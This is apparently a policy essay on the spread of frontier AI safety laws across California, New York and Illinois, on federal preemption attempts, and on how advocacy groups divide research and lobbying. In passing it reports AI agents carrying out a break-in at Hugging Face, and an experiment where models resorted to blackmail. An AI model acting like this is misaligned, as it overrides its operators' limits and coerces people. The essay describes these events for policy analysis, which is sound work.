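If California adopts the repairs its government proposed in November, other states may copy them, or Congress may forbid them before they take effect. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one government to another. Officials may learn from another government's results, or imitate a government they admire without checking how the policy worked there. They may also compete, for example by loosening a rule to stop a company from moving to a neighboring state. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found signs of all three in the spread of antismoking rules among 675 American cities between 1975 and 2000, and the effect of imitation faded fastest.

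A large market's rules can also spread through the companies that sell there. A company that sells in many places often finds it cheapest to follow the strictest large market's rules in all of them. It then has less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere, and may ask for them so that its rivals have to follow them too. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar "Brussels effect" of European Union law. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* suggests that SB 53 could have the same effect.

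### What New York and Illinois took from California

The clearest copying happened in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Illinois lawmakers modelled SB 315 on both laws, partly to further a national standard, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The table shows where they differ, based on Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

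| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Statement of who owns the developer | Not required | Required | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

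In every row, Illinois chose the stricter of the two earlier versions or went further. Its lawmakers can't have learned from the earlier laws whether the provisions reduce risk, because they passed the bill in May 2026, less than five months after SB 53 took effect and before New York's law had started. They could see only that two governors had signed such a text and that developers had not left California over it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories in which the strictest bills failed and more modest ones became law, but those results show only which bills can pass, not whether they make AI safer.

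States that copy each other's AI laws can also copy mistakes. Illinois adopted California's rule that loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents began the break-in that exposed the gap in this rule.

Competition between states seems to have mattered little. New York's act covers any model that a company develops or operates at least partly in the state, so a developer that moved its offices but kept its New York customers would still have to comply.

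Market pressure probably mattered more. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers argue that the three laws already amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models in every state. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the common template as a route to national rules, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at another firm, describes the Illinois act as one more piece of a patchwork.

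These three laws are better described as a "national standard". A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in all three, and one audit is enough because only one of the states requires audits. The cost of complying therefore depends more on the strictest clause than on the number of states, as long as no state forbids what another requires.

No Republican-controlled state has adopted the template. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same two thresholds and California's 15-day deadline, and a House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a White House office then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5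 per cent to 30.5, so the bill doesn't seem to have hurt him with his party's voters. He plans to reintroduce it.

Researchers could test how much legislators care about who else supports a bill by using the design of *Legislative support for environmental policy innovation*. This 2024 study surveyed state legislators about other states' environmental bills and randomly varied how much it told them about support from other legislators in a cross-state network.

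### Whether California copied the EU

Some lawyers think California followed Europe with SB 53. In an article for the privacy association IAPP, Fine wrote that the state had "once again followed suit", as it had with privacy law.

Most of SB 53's details have American origins, though. Its threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" is also in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, while the EU presumes a systemic risk at a tenth of that figure. The EU also requires developers to address the risks of large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American state laws on frontier AI do not. SB 53 also drew on the expert report that California commissioned after the veto of SB 1047, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The law firm Freshfields noted that the EU was discussing pausing parts of its AI Act around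 the time California passed SB 53.

California and the EU share several requirements, including published safety plans and risk assessments. But developers had promised much the same at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before SB 53 or the EU's code of practice existed. Two governments can adopt similar rules because both took them from a third source, which researchers on policy diffusion call Galton's problem. The EU more plausibly influenced another Californian law, SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* compares this requirement to a similar duty in the AI Act.

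### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Ceiling preemption displaces both stricter and weaker state rules, while floor preemption displaces only the weaker ones. A president can't preempt state law by executive order, and a federal agency can do so only within the powers Congress has given it.

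The table lists the main attempts so far. Most entries come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The entry on the failed defence bill comes from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | What it would do to state AI laws | Result by early December 2026 |
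|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Stop states enforcing most limits on AI for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Defence bill for fiscal 2026 | Preempt them in a second attempt | Failed |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge them in court; withhold some broadband money | No court ruling yet |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation only |
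| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Block laws on developing AI models for three years | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed statement by the FTC | Treat some as already preempted by federal rules | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bar new duties on developers in three areas | In a House committee |
| 19 November 2026 | Representative Trahan's revision | Displace only laws less protective than the federal one | Summary published, but no full text |

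Senate opposition to preemption was less firm than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Supporters had already cut the moratorium from ten years to five to win votes, and when that compromise collapsed, even the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, the vote showed that few senators would defend a ban on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them.

The executive branch has since had some success against state AI laws without a federal statute. Utah's bill failed after a letter from the administration, and Colorado replaced its AI law while the Justice Department was suing over it, before any court had ruled. Both states might have done the same anyway, and Colorado's law already had many opponents in the state. But a legislature that fears years of litigation or the loss of federal money may give in to a legal argument that would fail in court. The privacy group EPIC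 disputes that the FTC has any power to preempt state law.

The June draft combined preemption with new federal duties and drew heavily on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two main authors, as saying that these laws would be "federalized". In practice, federal versions of the duties would have replaced the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Trahan and the other main author, Representative Jay Obernolte, therefore split it up, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act.

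The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. The scope of "new" is unclear, because the summary also says the clause is aimed at the three existing state laws.

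### One national rule or many

The case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so a state that regulates training also affects people who can't vote for its legislators. California, for example, has only about 12 per cent of the American population. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and the federal government has intelligence about foreign threats and a testing centre that has agreements with five leading developers.

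Matt Schruers, who heads the industry association CCIA, added at the December debate in Washington that some state laws conflict. His example, reported by Keith, was online services that must verify users' ages but are barred from keeping the personal data they need to do so. He said that differing rules burden small companies most and that some may withdraw from a state. CCIA also claims that preemption would bring large budget savings, but its estimate depends on doubtful assumptions.

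States counter that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so preemption could replace working rules with weaker ones or none. The federal drafts borrowed heavily from the states, which suggests that Congress also needs their experiments. States can also correct mistakes sooner. California published proposals to close the gaps in SB 53 four months after the break-in, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. He was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who warned that companies would use the freeze in court against laws it was not meant to cover. If the federal government chose not to enforce a national law, nobody else could act unless Congress had left the states some power.

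Much of the evidence that a patchwork of state AI laws is burdensome concerns age checks, consumer products and other uses of AI, which the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave to the states. The act would override three state laws on frontier models, and those laws hardly conflict. Even Fiefia, on the other side of the debate, accepts that catastrophic risk is a matter for the federal government. The dispute over frontier models is therefore mainly about how strong the federal rule would be and whether states could add to it.

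The original FRONTIER Act is in some ways stronger than any state law. It would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $3 million in Illinois if the state treated it as one repeat violation. Unlike California's law, it counts loss of control as an incident even if no one is killed or injured, so it would probably have covered the July break-in. It would also let state attorneys general receive reports and enforce its main duties. Someone who cares mostly about catastrophic risk could reasonably accept a ceiling in exchange for these provisions if Congress corrected the law when it went out of date, but Congress often fails to do that.

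Trahan's floor would remove the need for that trade, but it leaves open how courts would decide whether a state law is stricter. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 72 hours but has low fines, while the federal law allows 15 days and has high fines. A court that compared the laws clause by clause would keep the state's deadline, while a court that compared them as a whole might strike the state law down. The drafters could avoid this uncertainty by listing the features on which a state may be stricter.

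The floor would also make a bill harder to pass. Companies were willing to accept federal duties partly to escape state ones, and a floor would give them less relief from state laws. Even before the midterms, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would need support from both parties. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

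### Three reversals

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Because no legislature had passed the order, Trump could revoke it without a vote. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but did not finish it in time. Repealing a finished regulation would normally have required another round of public comment. Only what others had taken up survived. The threshold is now in three state laws, and the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up at the same time as the order, still tests models under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A later president will be able to revoke Executive Order 14365 just as easily.

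Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was a statute, so repealing it took votes in both chambers of the legislature. It required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, Polis signed a replacement based on notifying the people affected. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The original act would have imposed costs on employers, banks, landlords and hospitals across the state, and it had not yet helped anyone who might have defended it.

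The EU's duties on high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were meant to use, which gave even supporters of the act a good reason to accept a delay. The duties on general-purpose models had already applied for a year, with a finished code of practice, and legislators did not change them.

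Lawmakers weakened the Colorado and EU rules before anyone had to comply with them. This fits the political scientist Eric Patashnik's argument in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform lasts when it changes institutions and gives people a stake in keeping it. For example, airline deregulation lasted partly because Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board and airlines rebuilt their businesses around open competition. But the start date may not be the main reason lawmakers weakened the AI rules, because those rules also covered thousands of ordinary businesses, while the rules on general-purpose models cover a few developers.

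Late start dates help a bill pass because they delay its costs. If Patashnik is right, they also make the law easier to repeal. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, so opponents have 18 months from the signing to remove the requirement before any auditor earns a fee.

### Whether to start with a modest law

A modest law can prepare the way for a stronger one. It can build evidence for later regulation, which Brookings describes as SB 53's approach. It also gives officials practice and may create allies. Subsidies for renewable energy, for example, helped build an industry that later supported taxes or limits on carbon. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with committees on AI and cites a finding that such states were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This is weak evidence that the committees led to the laws, since a state that worries about AI is more likely to have both.

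The opposite risk is that a modest law uses up the political opportunity to pass a stronger one and becomes the standard, as California's SB 53 largely did when Hochul negotiated New York's law. The June federal draft also copied California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents instead of New York's 72-hour one.

So far, each state's law has been stricter than the one before it. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, said New York had shown that SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling, and Illinois then added audits. But the laws have become stricter only about disclosure and checking. New York's original bill and SB 1047 would both have forbidden the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, and no state has enacted such a limit since. California's November proposal for emergency shutdowns comes closest, and the July break-in probably did more to prompt it than anything officials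 had learned from administering SB 53.

The effect of a weak state law therefore depends on preemption. If states remain free to go further, a weak law does little harm, because the next state can improve on it. If Congress sets a ceiling, whatever the states have agreed on by then could become the limit for the whole country. Advocates who fear this can insist on conditions in the state law itself. Illinois, for example, will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Congress could override this condition, but federal negotiators can learn from it what the state expects. New York gave its financial regulator the power to consider additional reporting requirements, so adding them may not require a new vote each time.

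### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026, just under a year later and 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

METR has measured the length of the software tasks that the best models complete half the time, counted in the time a human needs for them. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow about threefold in the year that SB 53 took, and about 500-fold in the 63 months before the EU's duties became enforceable. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated that the recent doubling time was about four months, or eightfold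 growth in a year. These figures describe only software tasks, and danger does not necessarily grow in proportion to task length.

The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them only because they were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared. If the act had passed in early 2022, it would not have covered the systems that now cause most concern about catastrophe. Being able to update a law may therefore matter more than passing it quickly, at least where the regulator has the staff to make the updates.

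### Agreements between countries

Diffusion also works well between countries, because governments can copy one another's rules without a treaty or a central authority. CSIS finds the same basic requirements in American state bills, the EU's code and the promises that 20 companies made in Seoul. Competition is probably much stronger between countries than between American states, because a government that fears falling behind a military rival has more reason to loosen its rules than New York has to undercut California. Countries can also withhold technology, as the United States did in June 2026 when it blocked foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

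Among countries, preemption has no close equivalent outside the EU, whose law overrides that of its members. A treaty binds only the countries that accept it, so any important government can in effect veto it by refusing to join. Many governments also need their legislature's approval, which in the United States means the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Kingdon's policy windows would therefore have to open in several countries at about the same time. Since 2023, interest has moved away from AI safety, and the government summits that began with that focus were named "AI Action" in 2025 and "AI Impact" in 2026.

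The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good international example in favor of starting modestly. It at first required countries only to halve their use of the main gases that damage the ozone layer, and three years later they agreed to phase the gases out. The treaty let members tighten existing limits by vote without ratifying them again, and it restricted trade with countries that had not joined. But substitutes were becoming available, and no country expected to gain a military advantage by producing more of the gases.

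International agreements can also be as easy to undo as an executive order. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, allowed either side to leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, without asking Congress, and the treaty ended the following June.

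## How organisations divide their effort between research, lobbying and public campaigns

AI policy organisations have a limited number of staff to divide between studying problems and drafting proposals, lobbying officials, and campaigning for public support. Some advocates think the field does far too much research and far too little lobbying and public campaigning.

### Whether ideas or political will are scarce

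Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington. In a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (Green-Lowe, 2025), he estimated that the field had about three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He treated the value of the field's work as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so excellent ideas have no value if nobody promotes them.

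He compares research to surveying on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but a crew of two will build more if both put up walls. Much governance research is also several steps from any decision. A paper on types of policy may help someone criticise a draft, which may help the drafter, who may help a lobbyist, who may persuade a legislator. At least five congressional offices he visited in December 2024 were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which he could tell them without any new research.

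*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) makes the same case from European experience. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, guesses that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He also lists known measures that go unused. For example, screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences is still not compulsory, although it is fairly cheap and even the Trump administration's AI plan mentions it.

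Segerie's other example is a set of ratings of AI companies' risk management by the non-profit SaferAI. The best company scored 35 per cent, and a company that copied every good practice found at any of its competitors would score 59 per cent. So even the best company could gain 24 points without new ideas. The other 41 points are for things that no company does well, and some of those may need research.

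Both men have a stake in the answer. Green-Lowe's series opened with an appeal for donations to CAIP, which most of the field's large donors had declined to fund. Segerie warns readers that his own think tank does the kind of work he recommends.

### One count behind both claims

Segerie took his figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate from Green-Lowe, so it is not a separate estimate. In 2025 Green-Lowe counted staff from the websites and LinkedIn pages of American organisations. He classified people by job title, so that a "fellow" or "policy analyst" was a researcher and a "communications director" an advocate, and he split managers and support staff between the two. He left out government employees, most professors and everyone in technical AI safety. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He did not publish the list, because some of the organisations prefer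 not to be known for their work on catastrophic risk.

The table shows how much the ratio depends on his choices. The last row uses his own guess that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as good at it as professionals.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's ten staff, whom he left out | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
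| With Epoch AI's 22 staff, whom he left out | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With researchers' own advocacy | 182 | 66 | 2.8 |

A ratio of about three or four to one therefore seems right for early 2025. It is probably too high for late 2026, since Public First and its super PACs did not exist when Green-Lowe counted.

The ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate can't by itself show that the balance is wrong. If the quality of ideas and the power of advocacy each grow in proportion to the number of people working on them, an equal split would be best by Green-Lowe's formula, and moving to it would raise the total value by almost half. But if a 1 per cent increase in researchers did 3.6 times as much good as a 1 per cent increase in advocates, the present split would be ideal. The dispute is about these returns, which nobody has measured.

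Segerie's evidence that hardly anyone mentions the worst risks also depends on how he counted. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for exact words and found "takeover" in one and "superintelligence" in 15. A reader had a language model check the same submissions for any concern about losing control of AI, which it found in 108, or 7 per cent. Segerie replied that only about ten of those mentioned extinction or people permanently losing power.

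### The case for more research first

The opposing argument starts from the difficulty of undoing a bad law. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses the American opioid crisis as an example. Voters wanted action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but these mostly dealt with prescriptions, an earlier version of the problem. The rise in deaths came from illegally made fentanyl, and deaths kept rising until 2022. The charity adds that a government finds it much harder to reverse a harmful policy than a think tank does to correct a mistaken report.

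An early attempt also makes later ones politically harder. Leicht points out that rules against future dangers impose burdens immediately, while their benefits come later and go unnoticed. The groups that organised against SB 1047 now know one another and which arguments work, so they can mobilise faster next time.

Several proposals that became law were unfinished. Illinois requires audits to follow accepted standards that hardly exist for frontier AI, and lobbying cannot produce them. Research also gets many advocates access to policymakers. Segerie says officials invite his group partly because they see it as a serious technical organisation. In his talks to policymakers, he always uses an experiment on "agentic misalignment", in which AI models given a goal and access to a fictional company's email sometimes resorted to blackmail.

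Green-Lowe replies that waiting would not have prevented opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and at least one would have noticed any serious bill, whenever it was introduced. Green-Lowe adds that advocates learn only by practising. The argument is convincing about the companies but less so about undecided legislators, who may judge the whole cause by the first bill they see.

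Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, worries that early action will lock in a bad approach. Segerie answers that if the chance of an AI takeover is anywhere near 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous. That follows only if the early law would reduce the risk. If it only used up legislators' patience, a higher risk would be a reason to draft the law more carefully.

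### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A researcher could test whether research or political will has been scarcer by reviewing every AI safety bill since 2023 that failed or passed in a weaker form. Research was scarcer if opponents mostly exploited faults in the bills that more work could have fixed, and political will was scarcer if opponents simply had the votes.

The July break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence of this kind. It fell outside California's reporting rules because SB 1047 was vetoed and SB 53 was narrowed at a late stage, and both decisions point at least partly to a lack of will. But Illinois then copied SB 53's definition of an incident, which suggests that nobody with influence there had tested the wording against a plausible accident. The right researcher might have caught the fault in an afternoon.

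On this evidence, the main shortage is votes before a law passes and technical content soon afterwards. Additional general papers on the risks of AI would not address either shortage. Green-Lowe would keep 10 or 20 per cent of the field on drafting, and people on the other side want much the same work, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to from their slogans.

A funder could test the rest directly by choosing 20 states without an AI safety law and randomly assigning ten to receive a paid drafter and ten a paid lobbyist. After two legislative sessions, it could compare how far bills had advanced and have outsiders rate the texts without knowing which group each bill came from. Twenty states are too few to detect a small difference, but Green-Lowe expects a large one.

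### Five ways of working

An organisation, or a person choosing a career, has more options than research or advocacy.

| Way of working | What it needs | What it can achieve | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job inside government | Usually citizenship, often a party | Writing rules and carrying them out | Mistakes that have the force of law |
| Expert advice | Technical reputation and trust | Better drafts and standards | Nobody uses the advice |
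| Professional lobbying | Contacts, a finished text, money | Changing a clause or a vote | Trading away the part that matters |
| Public campaign | Many supporters, a simple message | Making it costly to do nothing | Pressure for the wrong measure |
| Protest | A few committed volunteers | Attention at little expense | Putting off possible supporters |

80,000 Hours thinks that carrying out policies is often a bigger bottleneck than inventing them, which favours working inside government. Officials are also already in place when a chance to change policy arises. But nearly all jobs in Congress are partisan, and so are the most influential ones in federal agencies. A past donation can associate someone with one party and exclude them from these jobs while the other holds the White House. Junior civil servants may wait many years for influence, so the charity advises most people against starting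 there. It considers state governments faster and less crowded.

People who depend on access to officials often keep quiet about what worries them most. Segerie describes a joint submission by about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for limits on AI because of its dangers, but their text named no specific risk because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it and sent its own submission. The others' caution was reasonable, since one strange-sounding word can ruin a first meeting, but if every group reasons this way, officials will conclude that the experts aren't worried.

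Organisations can avoid part of this problem by specialising. Campaign groups can be blunt because they have no advisory role to lose, while technical advisers stay acceptable to officials. Segerie reports that a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together Canadian members of parliament from several parties, and that parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. A technical institute could hardly have run that campaign, though ControlAI would probably not be asked to write an audit standard.

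### How radical groups affect moderate ones

Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It may make moderates look reasonable or discredit everyone who shares the cause.

In the two experiments in *The Radical Flank*, participants read an invented newspaper article about a movement that was nonviolent, violent, or a mixture of the two. In the first experiment, the presence of a radical flank made people more willing to join or donate to the moderates. In the second, it only made them less willing to support the radicals. Identification with the moderates did not change significantly there, according to Faunalytics' summary of the research, *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*. The invented article in the second experiment also said that the two groups had once been united and had split, which may explain the different result.

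Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the effects of radical tactics and radical agendas separately. In two online experiments on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 people, radical tactics by one group increased support for a more moderate group, but a radical agenda did not.

The best evidence from a real protest comes from November 2022, when Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest and found that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But everyone in Britain could have heard about the protest, so there was no comparison group, and a UN climate summit was taking place at the same time.

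Moderate climate activists gained public support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals, according to *They're going too far*, a preprint on a pre-registered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns attitudes over minutes or weeks. Omar Wasow (2020) studied voting near black-led protests in the 1960s. White Americans who lived near nonviolent protests became more likely to vote Democratic, and those near violent ones became less likely to. Violence therefore seems to lose a cause votes, while peaceful disruption may slightly help its moderates.

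None of these studies was about AI, and only Wasow's, which included speeches in Congress, looked at legislators. AI groups also differ more in their demands than in their tactics. MIRI wants a halt to AI development and ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence, but both mostly use books, meetings and advertisements. If Simpson and his colleagues are right, demands like these do little to make a transparency bill look moderate. The research on tactics applies better to Stop AI, whose members have blockaded OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from a man who had been part of the group. Stop AI was right to publicly disown him and repeat its commitment to nonviolence, and the Austrian result suggests this was also good strategy.

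### Tax law, donors and parties

Segerie blames the shortage of advocates mostly on status, since researchers admire research. American tax law is probably another cause. A charity may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Most charities can instead choose a clearer limit based on spending. This lets them spend on lobbying 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their budget, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million on lobbying. A charity with a budget of $2 million can therefore spend $250,000, of which at most a quarter can go to asking the public to contact legislators.

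The limits on lobbying leave charities more room than many of them think. Lobbying means taking a position on specific legislation. It usually doesn't include a balanced study of a bill or technical advice that a committee has requested in writing. It also excludes comments on an agency's draft rule and talks with the White House about an executive order. This makes executive action attractive to charities, though it may achieve little if a later president reverses it, as President Trump did with the Biden order.

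Private foundations face a stricter rule and may not earmark grants for lobbying. They can give general support to a charity that lobbies, but many find it simpler to pay for research. Groups that want to lobby more set up a second organisation under another section of the tax code, as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund. The second organisation can lobby without limit, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible, which makes it harder to fund.

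The field also depends on a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It provided the $55 million that started CSET and has paid for much of the work at Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours. Even a good strategy may get no money if Coefficient Giving's staff think it is a mistake.

Several of these donors have ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large funder of AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic, and many of the company's early employees have promised to give away part of their shares. A law that helped Anthropic could increase the money available to groups that lobbied for the law. These groups would be easier to trust if their income didn't depend on one developer's share price, though this doesn't show that any of them has changed its views to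 please a donor.

Advocates must also stay acceptable to both parties, because a law needs to survive the next election. Green-Lowe advises groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, to hire people from both, and to have a colleague from each side read any public letter. He thinks it was careless to rely on Biden's executive order, which only one party supported. But his rule on endorsements lets either party stop a group from endorsing a bill by refusing to sponsor it. A group could reasonably drop the rule in a state where one party has held power for decades, though members of Congress from the other party may notice.

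### Who advocacy groups answer to

An unelected advocacy group can help write a law that binds everyone. Legislators need to know who is paying for its advice, but American law requires little disclosure. Charities report large donors to the tax authorities, although the public copies of those reports leave out the names. Lobbying organisations do not have to report their donors at all.

Full disclosure can also be dangerous. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from demanding the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members risked violence if they were identified. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities name their major donors to the state. AI groups have faced a milder version of the problem. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project,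 for information about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them, while the groups called the subpoenas intimidation.

A group can settle much of the concern about its conflicts of interest voluntarily by naming every donor who gives more than, say, 5 per cent of its budget and leaving small donors anonymous. It could also disclose its staff and board members' shares in AI companies. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director was engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher. Readers could take that into account, but someone without the connection still had to check the decision.

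Groups should be as open about their aims in public as they are in private. Segerie writes that nearly all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely with him obscure the subject in public. A legislator who finds out later may wonder what else they left out.

Segerie wants AI safety groups to agree on one demand, as the hundreds of member groups in the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons did. That campaign helped win a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 and received the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty took effect in 2021, but it binds only the countries that join, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A united campaign can therefore win its demand without binding the countries that matter most. Uniting behind one demand also leaves no group to object if the demand is a bad one.

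He also wants officials to hear the same warning from several independent sources, because that convinces people. Ten groups with the same main donor and briefing note aren't independent, and an official who takes them for ten separate judgements has been misled. The groups can avoid this by disclosing the donor and briefing note they share.

Advocates often claim to speak for the public, usually by citing polls. Polls show that most Americans want AI rules, but the same voters rank AI below prices and corruption. An advocate can fairly tell a legislator that most people support a measure when asked, but not that they are demanding it. Some older organisations have a better claim to speak for others, such as the Sierra Club, whose members elect its board. An AI group could elect its board the same way, but it would still speak only for its members, because people who join such a group worry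 about AI far more than most voters do.

Segerie proposes judging advocacy by how many minds it changes. Used alone, that standard rewards a group for persuading officials of something false. He also proposes that groups publish predictions before events, which is a better check because it holds them accountable when they are wrong.

### What AI governance researchers should work on

Perry and Uuk argue that political limits make many ideas "functionally useless", and they ask how many policy windows advocates can expect to get. People are bad at judging what will stay politically impossible, so it is risky for researchers to take this argument at face value and drop whatever no legislature would pass. After the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, a power to shut down dangerous AI models looked hopeless in California, but two years later the state government recommended one.

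How long the work takes is a better guide to dividing effort. A competent team can draft a licensing bill in a few months and update it each year, so the bill needs little attention while the idea is unpopular. Methods for checking that another country has kept its promise to limit AI training may take many years to develop, and nobody can speed them up much once leaders want a treaty. Suppose the work takes four years, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that such a treaty briefly becomes politically possible. Researchers who wait for that moment before starting will finish too late. If they start now, there is a 47 per cent chance that a treaty becomes possible at least once in the six years after they finish. Among ideas that are politically impossible today, those that need long technical preparation therefore deserve more work now than those that only need drafting.

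Other research can help make a policy idea feasible. Segerie wants studies of what leads ministers' advisers to shift their concern from hacking to loss of control over AI. He also wants engineers to build a shared library of safety techniques, because companies have less reason to resist rules they can follow cheaply.

A professional lobbyist who commented on his post described a trial by the research group Social Change Lab, in which about 3,500 people each read about one of eleven harms from AI. Job loss, the harm people tend to mention first, was among the least effective at making readers willing to act. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. One trial, reported second-hand, is too little evidence to base a campaign on, but advocates could apply results like these immediately, which is true of few papers on AI governance.

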